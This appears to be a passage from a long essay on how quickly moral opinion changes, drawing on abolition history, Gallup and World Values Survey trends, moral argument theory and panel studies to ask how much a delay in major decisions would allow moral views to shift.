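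Economic explanations of abolition go back to the historian Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were in decline and its new industries no longer needed them. Later historians found that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the slave trade. Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

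A different economic explanation, that industrialisation increased opposition to slavery, has better support. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) collected about 12,000 petitions that British towns sent to Parliament against slavery and the slave trade between 1788 and 1833. They compared these with the growth of industry in more than 9,000 parishes. Industry might have grown in places that were already more liberal, so they used coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills to predict where it would grow. Parishes with these advantages sent more petitions as Britain industrialised.

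Self-interest explains only part of this. Among members of Parliament, 30% of those with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 15% of the landed gentry, 7% of titled aristocrats and one manufacturer. Yet aristocrats were no more supportive of abolition than merchants, as they should have been if only money mattered. Manufacturers also appealed more to fairness and the prevention of harm in their speeches, even when the subject was not slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industry gave power to people who already held these values and had little to lose by acting on them. If they are right, the pace of abolition depended on how fast power shifted between groups, and more discussion among those previously in power might have achieved little.

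Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, doubts that discussion among the powerful achieves much. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she gives the example of Condorcet, a French philosopher who opposed slavery and the subjection of women. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately but thought most enslaved people should wait decades, so their owners would not be ruined. Anderson sees this as bias that careful reasoning failed to remove. In her view, people with power change their minds when those they have wronged make it impossible to carry on as usual.

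On this account, resistance is also evidence against the claims used to defend a practice. Enslaved people kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not move south to become slaves, which counted against American slaveholders' claim that their slaves were better off than Northern factory workers. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that the struggle continued after emancipation, when freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States fought over the terms of their work and so helped determine what freedom meant. The account fits the long gap between law and compliance, but it fits the British vote to abolish the slave trade in 1807 less well. Hundreds of thousands of people who had never met a slave signed petitions against the trade, and Parliament gave in without any disruption of daily life in Britain.

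Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, agrees that complaints from the oppressed are essential but is more hopeful about conversation. *A method for moral progress* (Kitcher, 2022) draws on the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He thinks the first two took longer than they needed to, while the third was unusually quick. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes his remedy, which he calls democratic contractualism. Everyone affected by a problem, or their representative, would join a conversation and try to understand one another's needs and feelings.

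If better methods could have sped up past reforms, then future reforms could move faster than the figures in the table, and a delay could achieve more. But Kitcher has no example of a society that used his method on a large scale and moved faster as a result. His three cases are all successes, so we can't tell from them whether failed reforms lacked the features they share.

### Whether Britain might never have abolished slavery

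Timing a reform from its first campaign assumes that someone will start one. Brown and MacAskill think the British campaign against slavery could easily not have happened. In Brown's account, nearly everyone in the empire except the enslaved benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. That changed with the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, in which Americans blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. After the war, opposing the slave trade became a way for people in Britain to show that they and their country were virtuous.

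MacAskill uses Brown's research in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown emphasises the unusual circumstances of the 1780s, whereas MacAskill emphasises the choices of activists such as Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who staged theatrical protests against slave owners in the 1730s. A society that wants to encourage moral change can make room for activists like Lay, but it can't deliberately create circumstances like Britain's loss of its American colonies.

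Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, objected that it would be a remarkable coincidence if abolitionism and the Industrial Revolution had arisen in the same country at about the same time without any connection. Brown agreed that historians had not settled whether the two were connected. Wiblin also objected that richer and better-educated societies tend to become more liberal. Brown gave this no weight, because the richest countries in eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and rich countries a century later were conquering much of Africa.

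Wiblin also suggested checking whether independent movements for related causes arose at the same time. If they did, abolitionism probably had a common cause with them and was less of a fluke. Figueroa and Fouka's data are some evidence of this, because industrialising parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities. This makes a purely accidental origin harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that slavery would have been the next target of reform.

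Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill leaves out most of what ended slavery. MacAskill says little about revolts, war or compensation payments, and does not mention Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. This is a good objection to the view that a few moral pioneers ended slavery. It also weakens the claim that slavery would have survived without them, because Haiti's revolutionaries did not depend on the abolition committee in London. Brown's statement that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force therefore seems too strong, though he is probably right that British diplomacy and naval power did much to spread abolition. If so, the many countries that followed Britain are not independent examples of moral reflection.

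Brown says that nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise, but he is fairly confident that the unlikely step was the start of a movement against slavery. Before the 1780s, no political elite in Europe or the Americas had seriously debated the future of slavery. Once a movement existed, it kept a lobby going for nearly fifty years, and a favourable moment was likely to come eventually. One came in 1832, when a reform of Parliament brought in members who owed less to the slaveholders.

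If he is right, the effect of a delay depends on whether a campaign already exists. Suppose, for illustration, that a neglected cause has a 5% chance of gaining an organised movement in any decade. The chance that one starts is then 5% during a delay of ten years, 14% during one of thirty years and 40% during one of a century. A new movement would need perhaps another thirty years to win its first national law, if it won one at all. Brown also thinks that movements make later ones more likely. Campaigners for women's rights learned from abolitionists, and the gay rights movement learned from the civil rights movement.

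### Groups that cannot campaign for themselves

Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about victims who can't protest is most serious if Anderson is right that the powerful give way only under pressure from below. Animals and people not yet born would then have poor prospects however long a delay lasted. Kitcher has a similar worry about people who could complain but don't, because they have accepted society's view of their proper place. He recommends regularly reviewing the roles a society assigns to different groups, and wants someone to speak for future generations.

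British abolition gives some grounds for hope, since most of its supporters were campaigning for other people. Brown says that none of the leading abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves. In 1822 Parliament also passed a law against cruelty to cattle, which couldn't campaign for themselves. So a campaign can succeed without the victims leading it or even taking part.

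Abolition was easier, though, because most people in Britain gave up little by opposing slavery. Brown imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people to sign a petition, and thinks they would have agreed readily because the burden fell overseas. Giving up meat, or paying much more for it, would affect most households every day. Animals also can't contest how others interpret a new law, as freed people did after emancipation, so enforcement would depend on inspectors and on campaigners who investigate farms.

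Brown thinks eating meat is the best modern comparison with slavery, since people know it involves cruelty but do it anyway because everyone else does. He would not be surprised if people in 30, 50 or 120 years looked back on it with disbelief. This was not a forecast, but even 30 years is about as long as the START agreements held.

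## How fast public moral opinion moves, and whether countries converge

The dates of past reforms show when laws changed, but not how many people had changed their views by then. For recent decades we can measure this directly, because pollsters have repeatedly asked new samples of the public the same questions.

### Fast and slow issues in the United States

Every May since 2001, Gallup has asked U.S. adults whether they find each practice on a list morally acceptable. Frank Newport reviews the results up to 2025 in *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*. The table uses Gallup's latest readings and adds two older questions, on whether people approve of marriage between Black and white people and whether same-sex marriage should be legal.

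| Issue | First reading | Latest reading | Points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interracial marriage | 4% (1958) | 94% (2021) | +14.3 |
| Legal same-sex marriage | 27% (1996) | 65% (2026) | +12.7 |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40% (2001) | 62% (2026) | +8.8 |
| Divorce | 59% (2001) | 74% (2026) | +6.0 |
| Polygamy | 7% (2001) | 21% (2025) | +5.8 |
| Abortion | 42% (2001) | 49% (2026) | +2.8 |
| Extramarital affairs | 7% (2001) | 8% (2025) | +0.4 |
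| Doctor-assisted suicide | 49% (2001) | 49% (2026) | 0 |
| Wearing animal fur | 60% (2001) | 57% (2026) | −1.2 |
| Death penalty | 63% (2001) | 52% (2026) | −4.4 |
| Medical testing on animals | 65% (2001) | 45% (2026) | −8.0 |

With about 1,000 people in each survey, sampling error alone could shift a rate of change measured over 25 years by nearly two points per decade. So we can't tell whether opinion on affairs, assisted suicide or fur has moved at all. At the other extreme, support for same-sex marriage rose 44 points between 1996 and 2022, or 17 per decade. At that speed, a ten-year delay would raise support from 42% to 59%.

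Americans have also turned against medical testing on animals, which is mildly encouraging for victims who can't campaign. But their views on fur are about the same as in 2001, and Gallup finds that young people are now the age group most accepting of it.

The typical opinion may move more slowly than this list suggests, because pollsters like to ask about issues that people are arguing over. The sociologist James Davis (1997) followed 51 questions from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that began in 1972. They covered race, sex and family roles, but also work and television. Nine had hardly moved by the early 1990s, including whether to allow abortion when a woman's health is in danger. Among the other 42, the median shift was six points in about two decades, or three per decade. The top quarter moved between 11 and 29 points, and the fastest was white support for laws against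 racial discrimination in housing. Davis called the overall pace "sluggish" and noted that interesting changes hardly ever appear from one year to the next. At this pace, a one-year delay would be too short for surveys to detect a change in most of these opinions.

Opinion can also move in one direction for decades and then reverse. Support for the death penalty jumped after the Supreme Court suspended executions in 1972, and it was still higher in the early 1990s than in the early 1970s. If a decision on it had been postponed in 1974 to give Americans twenty years to reflect, they would have been more in favour at the end. The trend has since reversed. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (2026) puts the peak in moral acceptance at 71% in 2006, and acceptance has since fallen by nearly 10 points per decade.

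Several liberal trends have also reversed recently. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support for same-sex marriage has fallen by six points since 2022, and acceptance of same-sex relations has fallen by nine. Most of the change is among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% to 37%. Democrats' support stayed at 87%, so the gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 50 in four years.

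Some one-year falls are bigger still. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% in 2025 to 58% in 2026, and acceptance of birth control from 90% to 83%. Acceptance of doctor-assisted suicide fell from 53%, as reported in Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans’ views on moral issues*, to 49% in 2026, according to the Miami Herald. If acceptance of having a baby outside marriage kept falling nine points a year, it would reach zero by 2033, so part of the fall is probably noise or a passing mood. Generational replacement is too slow to explain it.

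### Moral argument theory

One explanation for why some issues move faster than others is moral argument theory, which Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) set out in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* It rests on four assumptions:

1. In daily life, people keep coming across arguments about moral issues.
2. Nearly everyone gives weight to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but arguments about loyalty, authority and purity carry weight mainly with conservatives.
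3. Each position can draw only on certain arguments. Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, for example, and opponents to purity and authority.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that they consider relevant.

A position has an "argument advantage" if arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support its opposite. Such a position gains more liberals than it loses. Conservatives respond equally to both kinds of argument, so at first they show no net shift. But as more liberals adopt the position, conservatives hear the case for it more often and begin to adopt it too.

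The mathematical version is short. Let l be the share of liberals who hold the favoured position, c the share of conservatives and p the share of the whole population. In each period,

change in l = k × [(1 − l)p − (1 − a) × l(1 − p)]

change in c = k × (p − c)

where a is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1, and k combines how often people meet an argument with how often one persuades them. Inside the square brackets, the first term counts converts and the second counts defectors. If liberals and conservatives start out with equal support, conservatives stay put and liberal support grows by k × a × p(1 − p). Doubling the advantage doubles the speed. The speed also depends on how popular the position already is. With 5% support, a position gains ground at only about a fifth of the speed it would have at 50%, because so few people are making the case for it. On this model, ten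 years would do little for a cause that hardly anyone has taken up yet, even if its arguments were much better.

Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes the first large test, published in 2019, which covered 74 issues and 44 years of American polling. Positions with an argument advantage gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and larger advantages brought faster gains. Pontus Strimling, one of the researchers, says there that opinion on gay rights changed quickly because the arguments were so one-sided, while opinion on euthanasia changed slowly because both sides had powerful arguments.

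If discussion drives these trends, people who talk about politics more should be more likely to hold the views that public opinion is moving toward. Eriksson and colleagues found this pattern among liberals in two American surveys, and it was stronger on issues with a larger argument advantage. Among conservatives, those who talked about politics more differed little from those who talked less. These results fit the theory well, but the pattern among liberals could also arise because more committed liberals enjoy discussing politics more.

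### The test in 94 societies

Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies and preregistered their main analysis. They first asked 965 people in the United States and Greece to rate how well each kind of argument could support each side of an issue. The argument advantage is the average rating of the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for one side minus the average for the other. The American and Greek results were almost the same, with an agreement coefficient of 0.96, though everyone took the survey online and in English. The researchers then compared these scores with trends in international surveys since the 1980s.

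In the registered analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and speed of change was 0.87 across ten issues in one group of surveys and 0.54 across fifteen issues in another. With all the data it was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83), which means that argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in speed between issues. Although more than half the variation remains unexplained, that is impressive for a theory that leaves out wars, recessions and elections.

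The estimated rates are in log odds, which the table converts into percentage points for a country that starts at 50%. At the same rate, a country that starts lower or higher would move fewer points. For example, a country where 10% accepted homosexuality would gain about 7 points in a decade instead of 15.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Points per decade, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | +15 |
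| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 0.47 | −6 |
| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | +9 |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | +13 |
| Abortion can be justified | 0.20 | +6 |
| Euthanasia can be justified | 0.19 | +6 |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | −6 |
| Parents beating children can be justified | −0.28 | +3 |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −9 |

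Immigration is the theory's clearest failure. Arguments from fairness and liberty favour equal rights for legal immigrants, yet support has fallen. Strimling and colleagues suggest that migration has grown and made people worry about its economic effects, which the theory leaves out. The figure for beating children also moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. It comes from only 35 countries and was not part of the registered analysis, but children, like immigrants, have little political power.

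Opinion also moved faster in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness in their moral judgments, as the theory predicts. Those societies were already further along when the surveys began.

### Do better reasons win, or more persuasive ones?

These results alone don't support a defender of delay who claims that good arguments win if people have time to hear them, because the theory doesn't require the arguments to be good. The researchers measured whether people think an argument applies to a position, and a harm argument based on false claims could score as well as a true one. Defenders of the American sterilisation laws, for example, argued that they were preventing suffering.

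Arguments about purity or authority lose in the model because fewer people respond to them, which doesn't show that they are wrong. Someone who thinks morality is about harm, fairness and liberty can call most of the trend moral progress, but someone who gives loyalty or sanctity equal weight will think society is losing much of its moral knowledge. The data can't settle their disagreement.

The model also assumes that no new arguments are discovered, so opinion changes because existing ones reach more people. In the model, a delay could still be useful for spreading those arguments, but it would add no moral insight. This assumption matters most for questions such as the ownership of galaxies, where the best arguments may not exist yet.

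The economist Robin Hanson doubts that arguments change moral opinion at all. In Overcoming Bias' *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, he observes that each generation cites new authorities for moral arguments that earlier generations already knew. To him this looks like people justifying what they were going to do anyway. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*, he argues that rising wealth explains changes in values much better than a gradual discovery of moral truth does.

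Wealth alone does not easily explain why acceptance of homosexuality rises so much faster than acceptance of abortion in the same countries over the same years. The argument scores explain this difference better. But the two explanations could both be partly right, since prosperity might make people care more about harm and fairness and so make them easier to persuade. Experiments that expose people to different arguments test cause and effect better than trends do.

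### Countries have moved apart

Modernisation theory predicts that as countries industrialise and grow richer, their values will become more like those of Western democracies. In the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's version, people who grow up secure give less priority to survival and obedience and more to freedom and self-expression. If the theory held everywhere, a long delay would bring countries' values closer together as poorer countries caught up economically.

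Researchers have tested directly whether countries converge, using the 40 questions about values asked in all seven rounds of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. The data cover 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. For each question, the researchers calculated each country's average answer and then the standard deviation of those averages, which rises as countries diverge. As a check, they also measured each country's distance from the global median.

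Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift* that countries' values diverged overall. They moved apart on 27 of the 40 values. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The biggest gaps opened between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on questions of personal freedom.

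Australia and Pakistan are an extreme case of divergence. In their first surveys, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the latest, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. More often, countries moved in the same direction at different speeds. Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

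This is a problem for the simple version of modernisation theory. Richer countries tend to have similar values, but the researchers found no clear link across Asia and Africa between wealth and the distinctive values of the rich West. Neighbouring countries have become more alike. The association between geographic closeness and similar values roughly doubled over the seven rounds, from 0.16 to 0.35. Some sociologists had predicted this, arguing that each region would modernise in its own way.

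However, divergence may be a stage in a change that eventually reaches every country. When nearly all countries reject something, their average opinions are close together, so a gap opens when some begin to accept it. Strimling and colleagues found that the societies in the lead were also changing faster, which would widen the gaps for a time even if every society eventually reached the same view.

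An invented example shows how long that might last. Support for some practice starts at 40% in country A and 25% in country B, and it rises twice as fast in A (0.8 in log odds per decade, against 0.4 in B). The gap grows from 15 percentage points to about 27 after ten years and 35 after thirty. It takes about seventy years to return to its original size, and after a century it is 5 points. If real countries follow this pattern, a delay of ten or thirty years would leave them further apart than at the start, and only a much longer one would bring them closer together.

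Real countries may not follow that path. The divergence was clearest in the earlier rounds and then slowed. In 33 countries with data for each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s but no further apart in the 2010s. Some countries may be starting to catch up, or the divergence may only have paused. On average, Asian and African countries had hardly changed on the values that diverged most, which is hard to reconcile with slow convergence. The researchers also found no general trend in disagreement within countries.

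Hanson reads the results differently because he doesn't want values to converge. He worries about value drift, in which cultures adopt harmful values and there is too little competition between cultures to weed them out. He sees variety as a safeguard, so on Overcoming Bias he calls the divergence "mildly good news". His relief is limited because he thinks the world's elites are closer to the Western trend and other people tend to follow elites in the end. Few advocates of delay would share his whole outlook, but he has a point that agreement can be risky, since if countries converged on a mistake during a delay, nobody would be left to show them an alternative.

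### How well people judge past change

People's hopes for a delay probably depend on how much they think opinion has already changed. In Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni describes a study he ran with Jason Dana. They showed 943 Americans a selection of 51 polling questions and asked what percentage of the public had given a certain answer in the earliest and the latest survey. The average estimate of change was wrong on 98% of the questions. It was too large on 57%, too small on 20% and in the wrong direction on another 20%. For example, people thought support for banning handguns had gone up, when it had gone down.

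Older people estimated past opinion no more accurately than younger people, even for years they had lived through. Mastroianni and Dana trace most of the errors to a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is very liberal. People who hold this stereotype will tend to overestimate how much moral opinion would change in another ten years.

Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025), in *The accuracy of gist*, think this verdict is too harsh. They reanalysed the same data and two other studies, and found a correlation of about 0.7 between perceived and actual changes. Among people who thought an opinion had moved at all, 70% got the direction right. Both findings can be true, because with hundreds of respondents even a small error in the average counts as a bias, and people can rank issues correctly while misjudging how far opinion moved on each, which anyone estimating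 the effect of a delay needs to know.

People overestimate some shifts in opinion and underestimate others. Vartanova and colleagues note that people underestimate the fastest shifts, such as the one on same-sex marriage. Mastroianni and Dana found the same for interracial marriage. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The figure has since fallen below 10%, and few people realise how recent the change is.

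### A newly posed question: the moral standing of AI

Most of these surveys follow issues that people had argued about for generations. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) covers a new question, how people should treat AI systems, especially any that can feel. It began polling Americans in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report that moral concern for AI was already high in the first round and had risen significantly by 2023. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, reports that 71% of respondents in 2023 agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, but only 38% wanted them to have legal rights.

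Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. That is about 27 points per decade, though sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 40. Support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of 17 points per decade between 1996 and 2022. It is unclear whether people want a ban to protect AIs from suffering or to protect themselves from AIs, and both moral concern and fear of harm grew after 2021. In 2024, 17% of Americans believed that sentient AI already existed and another 38% weren't sure, so many were answering a moral question without a settled view of the facts.

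Opinion on new questions can also quickly become less accepting. When Gallup first asked about changing one's gender in 2021, 46% of Americans found it morally acceptable. Five years later 38% did, a fall of 8 points, or a rate of 16 points per decade.

Answers to a new question seem to depend heavily on who is asked. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the 2024 survey to a second sample from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In that sample, 57% supported the ban, nine points fewer than in the main sample. The Prolific group was more liberal, better educated and more used to AI, and showed less moral concern for it. Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained very little of the gap in moral concern.

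## Whether people change their minds or generations replace each other

Gallup polls a new sample of people each time, so its results can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. If support for a practice rises by ten points, millions of adults may have reconsidered, or older opponents may have died while younger supporters turned 18. The difference matters for a delay because people can reconsider within a year, while replacing a generation takes decades.

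In what sociologists call the active updating model, people change their minds for good in response to new information, arguments or experience, and each new view becomes the starting point for the next. In the settled dispositions model, people form a view early in life and return to it after temporary shifts. If everyone had settled dispositions, public opinion could change for good only through cohort replacement, as older generations die and younger ones with different views grow up.

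### Interviewing the same people three times

Telling the models apart takes at least three interviews. Suppose a woman says in 2008 that abortion should be legal after rape, and in 2010 that it should not. She may have changed her mind, or she may have misheard the question or been in an unusual mood during one of the interviews. If she changed her mind, she will probably repeat her 2010 answer in a third interview in 2012. If her underlying view stayed the same and one answer didn't reflect it, her 2012 answer is equally likely to match either of the earlier two.

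Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a formula:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where α is a constant, β measures how predictable people's answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. If people have settled dispositions, φ is 0.5, and the more they update, the closer it gets to 1. Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 followed three groups of Americans for four years each.

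Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of active updating on 75 of the questions, about 40%, and only weak evidence on most of the others. The question about abortion after rape had a φ of 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions. Even so, only 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all those changes had been temporary fluctuations, about half of these people, or 129, would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the difference, about 18, as the number of lasting changes. The number was probably nearer 37, because 37 people with lasting changes plus half of the other 220 makes 147, but that is still less than 2% of the sample.

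Gay rights were the most striking exception, with evidence of updating on all six questions. In those years Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage, as did some Republicans. Kiley and Vaisey think that an issue usually needs this kind of prominence before many adults revise their views, and that only a few issues can have it at once. If so, a ten-year delay might bring rapid change on only one or two moral questions.

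Updating also differed by age on 22 questions, and younger people updated more on 14 of them. For example, only people aged 30 or under showed evidence of updating on whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked the result with structural equation models, which are fitted to all three answers instead of predicting only the last. They tested each question separately in each group, for a total of 536 tests. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the tests and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Active updating fitted better in every group for only three questions, compared with 69 for settled dispositions. Those three questions were about reading a newspaper, owning a gun and going to bars, not moral opinions.

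Changes in moral opinion may depend especially heavily on generational replacement because people find many moral questions awkward to discuss. Researchers asked about 800 people in eight countries how hard their compatriots would find it to talk about each of 56 questions from the World Values Survey. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked among the hardest topics in most countries. Between 1981 and 2020, opinion on sensitive topics changed about as much as opinion on other topics, but more of the change was associated with people's year of birth. The effect was small, and the World Values Survey also draws a new sample each time, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether individuals change their minds.

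### How much of the long-run trend is replacement

Four years is a short time to look for moral change, and *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* covers more than fifty. In it, Allen Downey, who writes books about statistics, combines 53 questions from the General Social Survey into a single score, the percentage of conservative answers a person would give. People born in 1900 gave conservative answers to about two-thirds of the questions, and people born after 2000 to about 40%.

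Between 1972 and 2024 the average score fell by 16.4 points, or a little over three points per decade. Downey attributes about 11.8 points of this to generational replacement and 4.6 points, less than one per decade, to people changing their minds. The 4.6 points is a net figure, so we can't infer from it how many people changed their minds. If a tenth of the population had become more liberal and another tenth equally more conservative, the average would not have moved.

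In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) analysed 283 variables from the same survey up to 2018, covering behaviour as well as opinions. Differences between generations were larger than changes within them on 69% of the variables. But within generations, 48% of the variables moved in a liberal direction and only 11% in a conservative direction, which is hard to explain if adults never change.

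### Evidence that adults keep changing

Surveys that follow people for longer do find lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch 2023) used six such surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits. Adults made lasting changes on most measures, but the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* (Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues) puts the average change at 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, this would be a shift of about 3.5 percentage points if everyone moved in the same direction.

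Edelmann and colleagues argue that Lersch's findings are largely consistent with Kiley and Vaisey's. They think the two sides seemed to disagree because both had asked whether people change on a question, not how much. Across 609 questions, Edelmann and colleagues found that changes during the survey accounted for a median of 9.4% of the systematic variation in people's answers. The rest came from differences that existed when the survey began. Those include whatever people had learned as adults before their first interview, so the 9.4% understates the influence of adult life as a whole. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, presented in August 2026, reported that allowing for lasting change did little to improve predictions of people's answers in a British survey.

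Edelmann and colleagues found that, in the United States, lasting changes of opinion mattered less among college graduates than among other people on more than 80% of questions. They suggest that college settles people's opinions. A better-educated public might therefore hold more considered views but be slower to change them during a delay.

Old age doesn't seem to stop people changing their minds. *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) compared Americans aged 60 and over with those aged 18 to 39, using surveys from 1972 to 2004. Both groups changed, usually towards greater tolerance, and the older group often changed more. *Old Dogs, New Opinions* (Conner, 2008) reports that the older group became more tolerant of free speech for unpopular groups, while the younger group became less tolerant of it.

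The Wilson Quarterly (2008) adds that both groups became more conservative about premarital sex and divorce. It also notes that many older people had started with far more conservative views than the young, so they had further to move.

These results conflict with Kiley and Vaisey's less than they appear to. Downey's generations drift by 0.8 points per decade on average, or about a third of a point in four years, which is too little to detect in a sample of 2,000. Kiley and Vaisey also acknowledge that their method can miss change that everyone shares. If everyone becomes more tolerant by the same amount between interviews, the constant α changes but φ does not.

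### An illustration: how far replacement alone can move opinion

Imagine a country where adults live from 18 to 78, the same number of people turn 18 every year, and nobody migrates or ever changes their mind. In ten years, a sixth of the adults die and new adults take their place. Suppose that support for some practice is 30 points higher among the youngest adults than among the oldest, and rises evenly with year of birth. Overall support then rises by a sixth of 30 points, or 5 points, in ten years.

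For longer periods, we also have to assume something about the views of people who are still children or not yet born. The table gives results for two cases, one where each new generation's views shift as far from the previous generation's as they did in the past, and one where all new adults share the views of today's 18-year-olds.

| Length of delay | Share of today's adults who have died | Shift if new generations keep moving | Shift if new adults think like today's 18-year-olds |
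|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 years | 17% | 5 points | 4.6 points |
| 30 years | 50% | 15 points | 11 points |
| 100 years | 100% | 50 points | 15 points |

The choice of assumption hardly matters over ten years, but over a century it determines whether majority opinion shifts modestly or reverses completely. A 30-point gap is also fairly large. Downey's oldest respondents were 15 to 25 points more conservative than his youngest, and generational replacement moved his average by only 2.3 points per decade.

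With 17% of adults dying in a decade, replacement alone can move opinion by at most 17 points, and only if everyone who died was an opponent and every new adult was a supporter. Yet Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026) note in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* that American support for legalising marijuana rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years.

Kiley and Vaisey attributed the change in opinion on marijuana mainly to generational replacement. That can't be right if about 17% of adults die in a decade, and the blind spot in their method may explain the error. Many adults must have changed their answers, though Keskintürk and colleagues show that the data fit a small shift by many people about as well as a complete switch by a few.

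Support for same-sex marriage also rose too fast for generational replacement to explain. It went from 34% in 2003 to 49% in 2013 in polls cited by The Society Pages' *Same sex, different attitudes*. For replacement alone to produce this rise, new adults would have had to be about 90 points more supportive than the people who died. But Rosenfeld found in *Moving a Mountain* that no other measured opinion in the United States had changed as much or as quickly, so same-sex marriage is a poor guide to what a delay would do for moral questions in general.

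### Short delays, ageing populations and longer lives

Generational replacement would barely change opinion during a one-year delay. During a ten-year delay, it might move opinion by two to five points, which could decide a close vote but would not overturn most majorities. Everyone who would reach adulthood in those ten years would be at least eight when the delay began, so families and schools would already have started to form their views. These children will grow up whether or not there is a delay, but the delay affects whether they are old enough to vote when the decision is made.

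Population ageing slows replacement, but perhaps less than expected. If the number of people turning 18 in the imaginary country suddenly halved, opinion would move by just under 4 points in ten years instead of 5, because the oldest adults would still die at the same rate. Real older people also change their minds. In *In the Countries of the Old*, Cutler, Hardy and Danigelis (2018) found in American and European surveys that older generations often changed in the same direction as younger ones and at a similar rate. They concluded that the ageing of recent decades had not held back social change.

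Much longer lives would be a bigger break with the past. If medicine ended all deaths in the imaginary country, the average would still move as young people became adults, but half as fast, at 2.5 points per decade. If people then began dying again at 138, the pace would eventually return to 5 points per decade, but the gap between the youngest and oldest adults would have doubled to 60 points.

This assumes that the young would go on forming views of their own. They might not if people aged 130 still ran the schools, companies and government. Moral change would then depend on very old people changing their minds, and nobody has evidence about how they would behave.

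Defenders of delay can also argue from longer lives. In Bostrom's model, very few people die each year after a successful launch of superintelligence. Deaths would then contribute little to moral change, and the generations alive at the launch could remain a majority for centuries. If those generations hold mistaken views, it would be better to correct those views before the launch.

### Why replacement may not be reflection

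In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, and 47 years later only a quarter did. The Economist's *Talkin’ ’bout my generation* reports that opinion within each group of birth years hardly changed over that period. Most people who supported the ban in 1972 never changed their minds. Support fell as they died and people who had grown up with different views replaced them.

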